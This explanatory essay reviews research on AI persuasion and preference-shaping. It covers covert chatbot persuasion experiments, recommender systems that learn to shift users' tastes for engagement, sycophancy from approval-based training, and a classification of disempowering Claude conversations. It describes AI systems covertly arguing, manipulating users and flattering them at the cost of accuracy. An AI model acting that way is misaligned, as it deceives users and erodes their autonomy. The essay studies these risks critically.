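The two effects also occurred mostly in different people. Opinions changed mainly among those who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. The woman with the ageing laptop may already believe that people should repair their computers. If a chat gets her to order the battery tonight without changing that belief, an experiment that measured only her opinion would find no influence.

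Signing a petition takes a minute and costs nothing, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues do not assume that their results apply to harder actions, such as changing one's diet. They also paid people to take part. They suspect the main obstacle to this kind of persuasion is getting people to engage with the chatbot, since every strategy worked fairly well once people did.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

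*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment in which people mostly chose their own topics. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a chatbot built to argue against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was doing so. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

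Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. They would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 51st and 64th percentiles, respectively.

An effect as small as 0.034 standard deviations may be due to chance. For an experiment of this size, a rough calculation that assumes three equal groups and no adjustment for people's earlier opinions gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.12. Adjusting for earlier opinions would narrow the interval. Even 0.12 is only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

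The simplest of several possible explanations for the gap is low exposure, because people who use a chatbot for recipes and emails may hardly ever mention economic policy. If a full conversation's worth of argument moves a person by 0.36 standard deviations, and about one participant in eleven received that much over the eight weeks while the rest received none, the average shift would be 0.034.

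Alternatively, the subject may have come up often but the arguments had little force. A few sentences slipped into an answer about something else are shorter than a debate, and the user is thinking about her own question. Knowing how often the policy came up would show which explanation is right. If most participants discussed it every week, covert argument is weak. If hardly anyone did, the experiment shows mainly that people rarely talk to chatbots about economic policy, and covert argument might still work on subjects they raise every day.

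Secrecy probably doesn't explain the gap. Telling people that a chatbot intends to persuade them made it less persuasive in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) and made no detectable difference in *Just the Facts*, so disclosure is unlikely to have made the open conversation more persuasive.

Timing could explain some of the difference, because the open conversation came at the end, while the effects of covert arguments from the early weeks had time to fade. But if the open conversation's effect faded at the rate Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found for GPT-4o, it would still be about 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations after a month, roughly four times the covert effect.

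Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The experiment supports this conclusion for a policy that users have to bring up themselves. When people can choose whether to have the conversation, the one-point figure is a better guide than the 21-point figure, which describes what would happen if everyone had it.

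Among 50 million users, a one-point effect would still sway 500,000 people, the same total as for the invented chat adviser that changed one decision in 100. However, the true effect may be zero. The covert chatbot also argued against whatever each person already thought, so it pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions, and much of that influence would cancel out in a referendum. A company that wanted the policy to pass would argue only with users who opposed it. If they made up half of its users, a one-point effect would win over 250,000 people.

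### The attention bottleneck

Chen and Kalla's earlier work on the cost of political persuasion separated receiving a message from accepting it, and Simon (2026) and Tadepalli (2026) argue that receiving it is the harder step. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli argues that experiments make persuasion unusually easy because participants volunteer for long, detailed conversations, trust the AI by default and probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly.

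Tadepalli's evidence comes partly from the 2026 US midterm elections. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, and 1.7 percent of them replied. Of those who replied, 10 to 20 percent stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters texted, that would be 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. If one in five of those conversations changed the voter's opinion, the campaign would have won over at most 68 people.

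The reply rate is good evidence that a campaign will struggle to find an audience, though it comes from a single campaign. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns that used the technology to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them.

Tadepalli also points to the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90 percent of it on the Republican side, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This evidence is weaker because ads are not conversations, polls can be wrong for many reasons, and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the ads. A four-point polling error could easily hide an effect of half a point.

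Covert foreign campaigns have done no better, according to Tadepalli. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far operations spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

An experiment on Reddit is a partial counterexample. Gülen (2025) reports in *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade* that researchers secretly posted AI-generated comments on the forum r/ChangeMyView, and that these comments changed more minds than human ones did. Nobody had paid the users to read them, but people post on that forum to invite arguments against their own opinions, so the researchers didn't have to win their attention. The experiment shows that AI can persuade people outside a survey, but not that most people will listen to it.

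The operator of a popular chatbot, unlike a campaign or a foreign government, already has an audience. Tadepalli's essay covers AI systems that communicate opinions directly and excludes cases such as an AI that controls a platform and manipulates its recommendations.

Kalla's experiment shows that even an operator's advantage has limits. The researchers had access to their chatbot's users for eight weeks, yet the users' opinions barely changed. A user's attention does little to help an operator influence their opinion on a subject if the user never brings it up.

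Feeds largely avoid this problem, because a recommender system can show people subjects they didn't ask about. Among people who switched on X's algorithm, seven weeks of using it moved opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations. That is more than three times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument. The two experiments measured different opinions in different people, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that choosing the subject can influence people more than arguing well about it.

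### Advice people ask for

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to see a doctor, move her savings, accept a job or leave her partner has chosen the subject and is paying attention. She may be undecided, whereas Kalla's participants already had a view for the chatbot to argue against. She may also act on the answer the same day. A small effect on opinions about one economic policy is therefore poor evidence that chat advisers have little influence on personal decisions. The large effects of assigned political debates don't show how much influence chat advisers have on these decisions either, because people may be more careful when their own health or money is at stake.

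A shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) offers a more direct test, although the stakes are low. In it, 2,012 frequent readers of e-books browsed a real catalogue and picked a book to receive afterwards. Some used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. Others used a chatbot that listed sponsored books first, or one that actively promoted them.

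When the chatbot promoted the sponsored books, 61.2 percent of readers chose one, substantially more than in the groups where sponsored books only had better positions. The rate stayed well above that level even when the researchers added a "Sponsored" label and a warning. Some readers would have picked a sponsored book anyway, but the comparison separates the effect of conversation from the effect of a good position, which a feed can also provide.

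Aghion and Tirole's model helps explain why readers who made every choice themselves were so easy to steer. A reader can't know whether she will enjoy a book until she has read it, and a bad choice does her little harm, so she has little reason to investigate before following a recommendation. The model would predict less reliance on advice about savings, because she can compare interest rates in a few minutes and a mistake could be expensive. Her reliance on relationship advice is harder to predict, because the stakes are high but she has no simple way to check whether the advice is right.

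People may also argue less with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to a person. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies and argued against the participant's initial position. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

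In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many thought it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed. They apparently saw little point in arguing with it. A political experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) fits this explanation, because participants who read that the chatbot was biased against their party argued back more and were less easily persuaded.

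In ordinary life, this could make a chat adviser more influential than a friend who gives the same advice. Someone who plans to exercise in the evening will probably defend the plan if a friend objects, but may just accept the objection if it comes from a chatbot. This matters most when the advice is wrong, since defending the plan might have exposed the mistake.

Some people who follow personal advice would have done the same thing without it, so counting them isn't enough to measure the advice's influence. If a chat adviser tells people with a persistent cough to see a doctor, a researcher would need a comparison group, a record of who went and a later check on whether the visit helped.

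Such a study would also need to recruit people who have the problem, because someone paid to imagine a cough has no reason to book an appointment. People worried about a real cough, however, may already have decided to book an appointment. Researchers can't randomly assign people an illness or an unhappy marriage the way they can assign almost any adult to discuss almost any policy in a political experiment.

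Whether persuasion fades matters less for this kind of advice than for political opinions. More than half of the opinion change in the UK experiments had disappeared after a month, which would greatly reduce its effect on an election six months away. But a person who resigns on a chatbot's advice is still out of that job a month later, even if she no longer finds the argument convincing.

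## How systems can change what people want

Preference-shaping means changing what a person wants or values, rather than their beliefs about how to get it. For example, a woman who has spent a year watching gadget videos in a feed might now buy a new laptop every spring. The feed could have changed a belief, for instance by convincing her that laptops rarely last longer than a year. It could have changed only her choice, if she would still rather repair her old laptop but never sees a repair kit. Or it could have changed her preference, if she knows how long laptops last, has seen the repair kit and wants a new laptop anyway.

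An experiment could help tell these apart. Researchers would show gadget videos to a random half of a group for several months and other videos to the rest. A few weeks after the videos stopped, they would offer everyone the same laptops and repair kits at the same prices. If both halves chose alike, the videos had probably affected only what people saw, or their effect had worn off. If the gadget viewers still bought more laptops, the researchers would tell everyone how long laptops last and let them choose again. The videos had probably changed a belief if the gap closed, and a preference if it didn't. But the gap could also remain because the videos had changed a belief that the researchers didn't think to ask about, such as the belief that colleagues look down on people with old laptops.

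Platforms mostly rely on clicks, which are weak evidence of what people want. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicks because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. The software has identical records for both, but only Alice is likely to want an article about national politics next. Rising clicks are also ambiguous. According to *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), when software keeps learning from its users, it becomes hard to tell whether the software has learned their preferences or changed them.

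The average view among a platform's users can change without anyone changing their mind. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a news outlet whose inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. To rule out this kind of turnover as the cause, researchers have to follow the same people over time, including those who leave.

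### Why changing tastes can pay

Suppose a feed can show a user two kinds of items. Ordinary items get an average of 0.5 clicks per showing. Provocative items average only 0.4 for the first five showings, but by then the user has developed a taste for them, and they average 0.8 after that. Over 20 showings, ordinary items get 20 × 0.5 = 10 clicks, and provocative items get 5 × 0.4 + 15 × 0.8 = 14.

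A company might train its feed by reinforcement learning, in which software tries different ways of choosing items and moves towards those that produce the most reward. If the reward is the number of clicks over 20 showings, the software will end up choosing provocative items, because sequences that start with them end with more clicks. This can happen without anyone programming the software to change the user, and without the software having any concept of taste.

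Changing the user's taste produces more clicks only if the software counts clicks over at least seven showings. After six showings, provocative items have an expected total of 2.8 clicks, compared with 3 for ordinary items. After seven, the totals are 3.6 and 3.5. A feed that maximises only the next click always shows an ordinary item, which has 0.5 expected clicks compared with 0.4 for a provocative one, so the user never develops a taste for provocative items.

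Such a feed can still change her tastes by accident. Suppose one item in ten is provocative, because the software must keep testing its predictions. After 50 showings, she has seen five provocative items and acquired a taste for them. The software now predicts 0.8 clicks from a provocative item and 0.5 from an ordinary one, so it shows her little else. Both feeds would have the same autonomy level, since each only chooses what to show next.

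Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved a more general version of this result in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their theorem covers a simplified case in which a person has one of two sets of tastes and can't go back after changing. Suppose the software can get more reward per step in the long run from the new tastes than it ever could from the old ones, for example 0.8 clicks rather than 0.5. Then, over a long enough period, every strategy that maximises total reward changes the person's tastes.

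Optimising only one step ahead isn't a reliable remedy, because some kinds of influence benefit the platform immediately but harm it later. Clickbait gets more clicks today but makes users trust the recommendations less. A feed that maximises the next click will keep showing it, while one that optimises over a longer period may stop. Carroll and colleagues note that this problem was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

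### Experiments on simulated users

An incentive to change users has no effect if the software's training does not reveal it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve the software's performance, "revealed" if the software would learn that behaviour with enough training, and "pursued" if the software behaves that way. In the invented feed, the incentive to build a taste for provocative items is present, but training only on the next click does not reveal it.

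Krueger and colleagues used a game to test how well such an incentive stays hidden. In the game, a program plays against its own previous move. If it defects instead of cooperating, it scores half a point more in the current round but a full point less in the next. A program that learns only from the current round should always defect, and programs with ordinary training almost always did.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. Each one still learned only from the current round, but the selection between copies made later rounds affect training again.

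On a simulated news site, the same kind of selection made programs better at predicting clicks, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. Only programs that predicted more than 60 percent of clicks correctly caused this extra change. Moving programs between copies of their environment, so that they didn't benefit from their own earlier actions, greatly reduced the problem in the game but did not work well on the news site.

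A company makes a similar selection when it tries several feeds designed to get the next click and keeps the one with the most clicks after three months. That feed might favour long-term changes in users without anyone having designed it to, but Krueger and colleagues did not test this.

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for a recommender system that manipulates people's opinions as part of a strategy to increase long-term engagement. Their definition compares the system with the same software learning in a world where recommendations don't affect what people want. If the software would recommend something different in that world in at least one situation, the system is exploiting user tampering. The feed that maximises clicks over 20 showings meets this definition, because it would show ordinary items if provocative ones always earned 0.4 clicks.

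Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users, who each received 30 recommended articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking on any other. They assumed that articles from the opposing side make people more partisan, so each one raised a user's chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75 percent.

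The software learned to take advantage of this, and tampered with every user except the centrist. For roughly the first quarter of the recommendations, it showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed which way they leaned. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, although these users seldom clicked on them. It could then return to left-wing articles and get more clicks than before.

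Real people may not react like this. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, adding credible news with a range of political views to people's feeds slightly reduced polarization. If opposing views make people less partisan, the software's strategy would lose clicks.

In an earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed checking for such effects before releasing a recommender system. Their method trains a model on records of what users saw and chose, then predicts how their tastes would change under the new system. It compares these predicted tastes with users' original tastes and with those they would have developed from randomly chosen items, a rough substitute for having no recommender system. The table gives the value of the items that simulated users picked, judged by each set of tastes.

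| What the recommender system maximises | By users' tastes at the time | By their original tastes | By tastes developed from random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system that maximised long-term engagement scored best when judged by the tastes it had helped to create and worst when judged by the other two sets of tastes. The system that maximised immediate engagement shifted tastes in the same direction, but less. The penalty kept people much closer to their original tastes and reduced engagement by about 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but it would probably matter to a company that sells advertising.

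All these users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the rules by which their tastes changed. Krueger and colleagues assumed that showing people an article always increases their interest in its topic, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which changing tastes would improve the system's performance. The experiments are good evidence that software can find a way to improve its performance by changing users if there is one, but not that there is one for real people. They also don't separate preferences from beliefs. Kasirzadeh and Evans use the two words interchangeably, so a "taste" in their simulation could just as well be an opinion about the facts.

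*SimUSER* (2025) simulated users with language models, so nobody had to write a rule for how tastes change. A recommender system showed 50 of these simulated users only action and horror films. After more than 20 pages of recommendations, they tended to give higher ratings to the kinds of films they had seen most. The paper presents this as a sign that the simulation reproduces a known human tendency to like what is familiar. But language models are trained on a lot of text about that tendency, so the simulated users may be imitating descriptions of people rather than reacting as people would.

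### Evidence from real users

Tests on real people are harder to run. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that platform policies and short observation periods limit these tests, while the results of simulations depend on their assumptions.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a real platform. The platform ran a temporary campaign for the good of society, which changed what users did while it lasted. The recommender system learned from this behaviour and changed the mix of categories in their feeds. This made the platform more engaging, and the effect continued after the campaign ended.

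The experiment confirms one part of the theory, because a recommender system turned a short-lived change in people's behaviour into a lasting one. But the system may only have detected interests that people already had. The researchers suggest using such campaigns to find users' "latent preferences". To show that tastes had changed, they would need evidence other than clicks of what people wanted before the campaign.

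The experiment that switched on X's algorithm is similarly ambiguous. It changed which political issues people thought should have priority, but this could reflect a change in their values or in their factual beliefs. For example, someone who has read many posts about crime may have the same values as before but now believe that crime has risen. Neither experiment shows a feed changing people's tastes because doing so earned more engagement.

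### Chatbots that learn from approval

Chat advisers can have a similar incentive, except that they are trained to win approval rather than clicks. Developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a "preference model" to predict which answer people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly. Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. An answer can therefore score well because it is good or because it has persuaded the reader that it is, for instance through flattery, an authoritative tone or omissions.

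One likely result is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. If the woman with the ageing laptop says she deserves a new one, a sycophantic chatbot will tell her she does. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested how such answers affect people.

The clearest effect is on beliefs. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule while talking to an AI system. A popular chatbot's normal replies made people more confident but brought them no closer to the right answer. Showing people only evidence that fitted their guess had much the same effect.

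Sycophancy can also change what people intend to do. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied conversations about real conflicts between people. Participants who talked to a sycophantic AI became less willing to repair the relationship and trusted the AI more. Their values may have stayed the same, since becoming convinced that they were right would by itself give them less reason to apologise.

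The best evidence of a changed preference comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which reports five studies with 3,075 participants and 12,766 conversations. One study followed a representative sample of Americans for three weeks. The AI reliably made participants feel understood and validated, feelings they associated more with close friends and family. Over time, they found dealing with other people more effortful and less satisfying. The researchers suggest that effortless understanding from an AI raises the standard people use to judge their relationships.

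A higher standard for friends is close to a changed preference, because it concerns what people find satisfying rather than what they think is true. But three weeks is too short to show whether the new standard lasts. People may also have correctly learned that talking to a chatbot takes less effort than talking to a brother.

Not every long study has found an effect. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a four-week randomised trial in which Fang and colleagues assigned people to use chatbots in different ways and found no significant differences between the groups. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but loneliness may have caused the heavier use.

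### What 1.5 million conversations contained

These experiments tested particular kinds of conversations and don't show how often such conversations occur in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues got a better idea of this by classifying 1.5 million Claude conversations. They looked for three ways an AI system can disempower a person: by making her beliefs about reality less accurate, by leading her to value judgments that don't reflect her own values, or by leading her to act against those values.

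They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, which would distort her beliefs. It might pressure her into thinking that economic needs matter more than wildlife, which would distort her value judgment. Or it might write a public comment for her that doesn't express her position, which would distort her action if she sent it.

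A small Claude model first removed conversations where disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then rated each remaining conversation's potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. The rates below are shares of all the conversations, and the moderate rates are approximate.

| Potential for distorted | Example of a severe case | Moderate rate | Severe rate | Severe cases per 100 million conversations |
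|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 76,000 |
| Value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | 48,000 |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions to Claude, in several areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 17,000 |

Adding up the last column would overstate the total, because one conversation can appear in several rows. The order of the rows also depends on the severity threshold. Distorted actions have the lowest severe rate but the highest moderate rate, almost 900,000 in every 100 million conversations. Many users in these conversations repeatedly asked what to do or had Claude write messages to a partner that they seemed to send unchanged.

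These figures measure potential harm, not proven harm. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to the risk a patient takes in relying on a doctor, who controls both the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. Whether the patient is harmed depends on how the doctor uses that position.

The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user's regret, and found signs of distorted actions in 0.018 percent of conversations, or 18,000 per 100 million. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote and then said things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no such signs of distorted value judgments. This is weak evidence that there were none, because someone whose values have changed may see nothing to regret. The study therefore shows how often people let Claude judge right and wrong for them, but not how often Claude changes what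 they value.

Errors by the rating model matter a lot when rates are this low. Its ratings were within one severity level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time. But if it wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors could account for the entire severe rate for value judgments. The first filter also wrongly removed slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations, so the study missed some real cases.

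The above-average approval for such conversations, mentioned earlier, comes from a separate set of over 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was below average when there were signs that the user had acted on Claude's words and regretted it, but above average when the user had apparently adopted a false belief. Users who rate conversations may not be typical, but a company that relied on these ratings would miss users who didn't realize its chatbot had misled them.

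Training on approval does not necessarily make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to select among them. Selecting from more answers did not much change how often the selected answer was disempowering. The model, which Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers, therefore favoured disempowering answers less than users' ratings would suggest, but it did not reliably reject them.

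In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause could be a change in the models, in who uses them or in who leaves ratings. Anthropic stresses that users mostly asked for these answers, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and that Claude complied. It concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but won't be enough.

### When a changed preference is objectionable

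If people ask for this kind of influence and are happy with the result, it is not obvious that anything has gone wrong. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper illustrates the difficulty with a man called Bob, who would object to his feed turning him into a conspiracy theorist but would be delighted once it had. He would rate being shown conspiracy theories at −100 before the change and +100 after it. A feed that maximises the sum of his ratings over at least three turns will convert him, since −100 + 100 + 100 is more than the zero it gets by leaving him alone.

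We can't tell from the numbers whether Bob's preferences before or after the change are the right ones. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can fit a case where the influence seems desirable, such as one in which Bob hates exercise until he gets fit and then loves it.

Judging a change in someone's preferences by what they wanted beforehand works well for addiction, because few nonsmokers want to become people who need a cigarette every hour. But this test would also rule out much of education. A fifteen-year-old who finds poetry pointless may not want a teacher to make her love it. For an acquired taste, the result depends on whether we ask if the person wants the thing now or if they would want to come to like it. Someone who hates coffee doesn't want to drink it, but may not mind becoming a person who likes it.

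Software that serves only people's original wants can also trap them in those wants. A therapy chatbot might keep encouraging unhealthy ways of thinking that its user would otherwise have come to question. Such software could even make someone unhappy by giving him what he asked for. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who wants above all to be a poet but will hate the life once he has it.

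The later self is a better judge of education, since the student who now loves poetry is glad to have had the lessons. The coffee drinker is content too, but so are the converted Bob and some smokers. If a system is scored on the approval of the person it has changed, it can succeed by changing her into someone who approves. The Claude users who adopted false beliefs and still gave a thumbs up may be a real example.

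Another candidate is an informed self, who knows all the relevant facts and what life would be like with either set of wants. She would probably refuse the cigarettes, accept the poetry and not care much about the coffee, which matches what most people think about all three. But nobody can ask her, so the system's designer has to guess what she would say, and may guess that she shares the designer's values. Lukes's critics raised a similar objection to his claim that power can shape people's wants. It may also be impossible to know what loving poetry is like without already loving it.

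Judging the process by which preferences change avoids having to choose between a person's earlier and later selves. Krueger and colleagues, for instance, don't want to prevent preference changes that come from good arguments or evidence. By this standard, a teacher who explains why a poem works has done nothing wrong, but nicotine is unacceptable because it changes preferences without either. The standard also rules out coffee, which people learn to like by drinking it, and some of the best education, since many children come to love reading only after adults have made them do it.

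Under a looser standard, changing a person's preferences is acceptable if she knew they might change, agreed to it and could stop. Drinking coffee easily meets this standard. A smoker who read the warning on the packet knew the risk and accepted it, but addiction makes it hard to stop. Compulsory schooling is still a problem because children don't agree to it. Most people accept it only because they trust adults to choose well for children.

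This looser standard is probably the most practical for feeds and chatbots, because a company can check what it told its users and whether they could switch something off, but can't observe what they would want if they knew everything. The feed that builds a taste for provocative items would fail this standard because, although its user can close the app, nobody told her that her tastes might change or asked whether she minded.

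A company could ask people about their meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes or someone's wish to enjoy jazz. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* argues that preventing manipulation depends on knowing them. But meta-preferences can change too. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order a burger. She may be giving in to temptation, or she may have sensibly decided that her rule was too strict.

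Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible goals for a system that can change its users, including serving the user's earlier self, later self or some privileged self. Every goal either allowed influence that seems wrong or made the system too cautious to be much use. The most cautious goal lets a system act only if every self it could produce would consider the result at least as good as having no system. In Bob's case, the feed can meet that condition only by leaving him alone.

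## How influence could be measured

Researchers can measure how much a system changes people without first settling which changes are acceptable. The most developed proposal, in Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Power* (2022), is to measure a company's power by how much people would change if the company changed its algorithm. Regulators often use prices or market share instead, but these are hard to apply to a video platform. It charges most users nothing, and its market is hard to define because it serves viewers, advertisers and video makers at once.

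### The largest change an operator could cause

Performative power is the largest average change in a population that the operator of an algorithmic system could cause by altering it. In symbols:

*P* = sup (1/|*U*|) Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z_f*(*u*))]

- *U* is the population, such as everyone who uses a feed, |*U*| is the number of people in it, and *u* is one of them.
- *F*, the set over which the supremum runs, contains the changes the operator could make at a given time. One such change, *f*, might be to give replies less weight in the ranking.
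- *z*(*u*) is the data of interest about person *u* under the current system, for example how many minutes of gadget videos she watches a day. *z_f*(*u*) is what that number would be if the operator made change *f*.
- dist is the distance between the two. For minutes, it can simply be the difference, ignoring whether she watches more or less.
- E is the expected value, or average over chance, because the same person may watch more on one day than on another.
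- Σ adds up the distances for everyone in *U*, and 1/|*U*| turns the total into an average per person.
- sup, the supremum, picks the change with the largest average. (Strictly, it is the lowest number that no change exceeds, which makes a difference only if the operator has infinitely many options.)

If the operator of a feed could make only three changes, which would alter daily viewing of gadget videos by an average of 2, 5 and 12 minutes, the operator's performative power over that viewing would be 12 minutes, the largest of the three effects. Researchers who tested only the first change would learn only that it is at least 2 minutes. Any one experiment gives a lower bound, because the operator may have a stronger option that nobody tested. Facebook's three-month test of chronological feeds, for example, can't show how much Meta could change its users' politics with some other ranking.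 A company that chooses its own tests can therefore game the measure by testing weak changes and truthfully reporting a small effect.

The opposite mistake is to include unrealistic changes in *F*. If *F* allowed the operator to show only gadget videos, the figure would be enormous, even though most users would soon leave.

Performative power is an average, so if *U* contains only users, it doesn't measure whether a feed has a thousand users or 20 million. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains how to account for reach by widening the population. If 20 million of a country's 100 million adults use the feed, 12 minutes per user is at least 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 minutes per adult.

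Hardt and colleagues also connect performative power to a company's incentive to change its users' tastes. They compare a company that only learns to predict people's present behaviour with one that also steers them towards behaviour it can predict better. Under certain mathematical conditions, the most a company can gain by steering is proportional to its performative power, so a company with very little of it has little reason to steer. In a simple model of people who adapt to an algorithm's decisions, performative power is greater if a company can treat each person differently, and falls to zero if two companies offer perfectly interchangeable services. Social media apps are not interchangeable in this sense, since a person's friends may all be on one of them.

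### When opposite effects cancel out

Suppose a new ranking rule changes users' support for a policy, measured from 0 to 100. Half the users move up 10 points and half move down 10. The average effect is (10 − 10)/2 = 0, but the average distance moved is (10 + 10)/2 = 10. Performative power is calculated from the distance, so it would reflect a large change that an ordinary experiment, which measures the average effect, would miss.

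The experiment can't measure how far the new rule moves each person's answer, because each person gets only one rule and nobody knows what she would have answered under the other. If half the users would rate their support for the policy at 45 under the old rule and half at 55, and the new rule moves the first half to 55 and the second half to 45, then half the people in each group will answer 45 and half 55. The two groups' results will look identical, even though the new rule moved everyone who got it by 10 points.

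The average effect still gives a lower bound on how far people moved. If a group's average rises by 3 points, its members moved by at least 3 points on average, and by more if some moved down. In the swap, this bound is zero, which is correct but doesn't help measure how far people moved.

Researchers can do better if they know something that predicts which way people will move. In this example, they could ask everyone's opinion beforehand. People with the new rule would end up 10 points above those with the old one if they started at 45, and 10 points below if they started at 55. The average size of the two effects, ignoring direction, is 10 points. The study of climate messages described earlier found opposite effects by separating people according to their views of scientific authority.

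Recording how far each person's answer moves between two surveys isn't enough to measure a feed's influence, because people's answers drift even without it. If they drift by an average of 5 points in a month, a feed with no influence would appear to move people by 5 points on average.

### Moving search results

Hardt and colleagues suggest estimating performative power from the effect of an item's position. On a page with two places for content, the causal effect of position is the absolute difference between how often people choose the top item when it stays there and how often they choose it when it trades places with the one below. An operator could make this swap for every user by slightly adjusting the scores that rank the items, so the swap belongs in *F*, and performative power must be at least as large as the swap's effect.

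They apply this to a 2015 study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam, which compared ads that narrowly won the top place with ads that narrowly missed it. The top place added 0.0048 clicks per showing, or about one extra click in 208 showings. Ads in the second place received 0.023 clicks per showing, so the increase was 21 percent.

Extending the argument from individual viewers to the whole population requires assuming that what one person sees doesn't affect what another chooses. This assumption is reasonable for search ads, because people rarely see each other's clicks, but poor for a social media feed, where one user's repost becomes part of another's feed.

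In a later field study, *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) directly tested the effect of a search result's position. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that rearranged some of their search results before the page appeared. For each search, the extension chose at random whether to leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, hide the ads and shopping boxes, or combine these changes. The changes took about 40 milliseconds, and early users gave no sign of noticing them. Between September 2023 and January 2024, the study collected 45,625 usable clicks, nearly 99 percent of them on Google.

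People clicked on Google's top result 43 percent of the time when it stayed first, but only 24 percent of the time when the extension moved it to second place, a 44 percent drop in clicks. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. On searches that produced a shopping box, the top result received 66 percent fewer clicks when it was one place lower on a page with ads and boxes than when it was first on a page without them.

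Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average. Quality still made some difference, because Google's first choice got more clicks in the top place than other results did when moved there.

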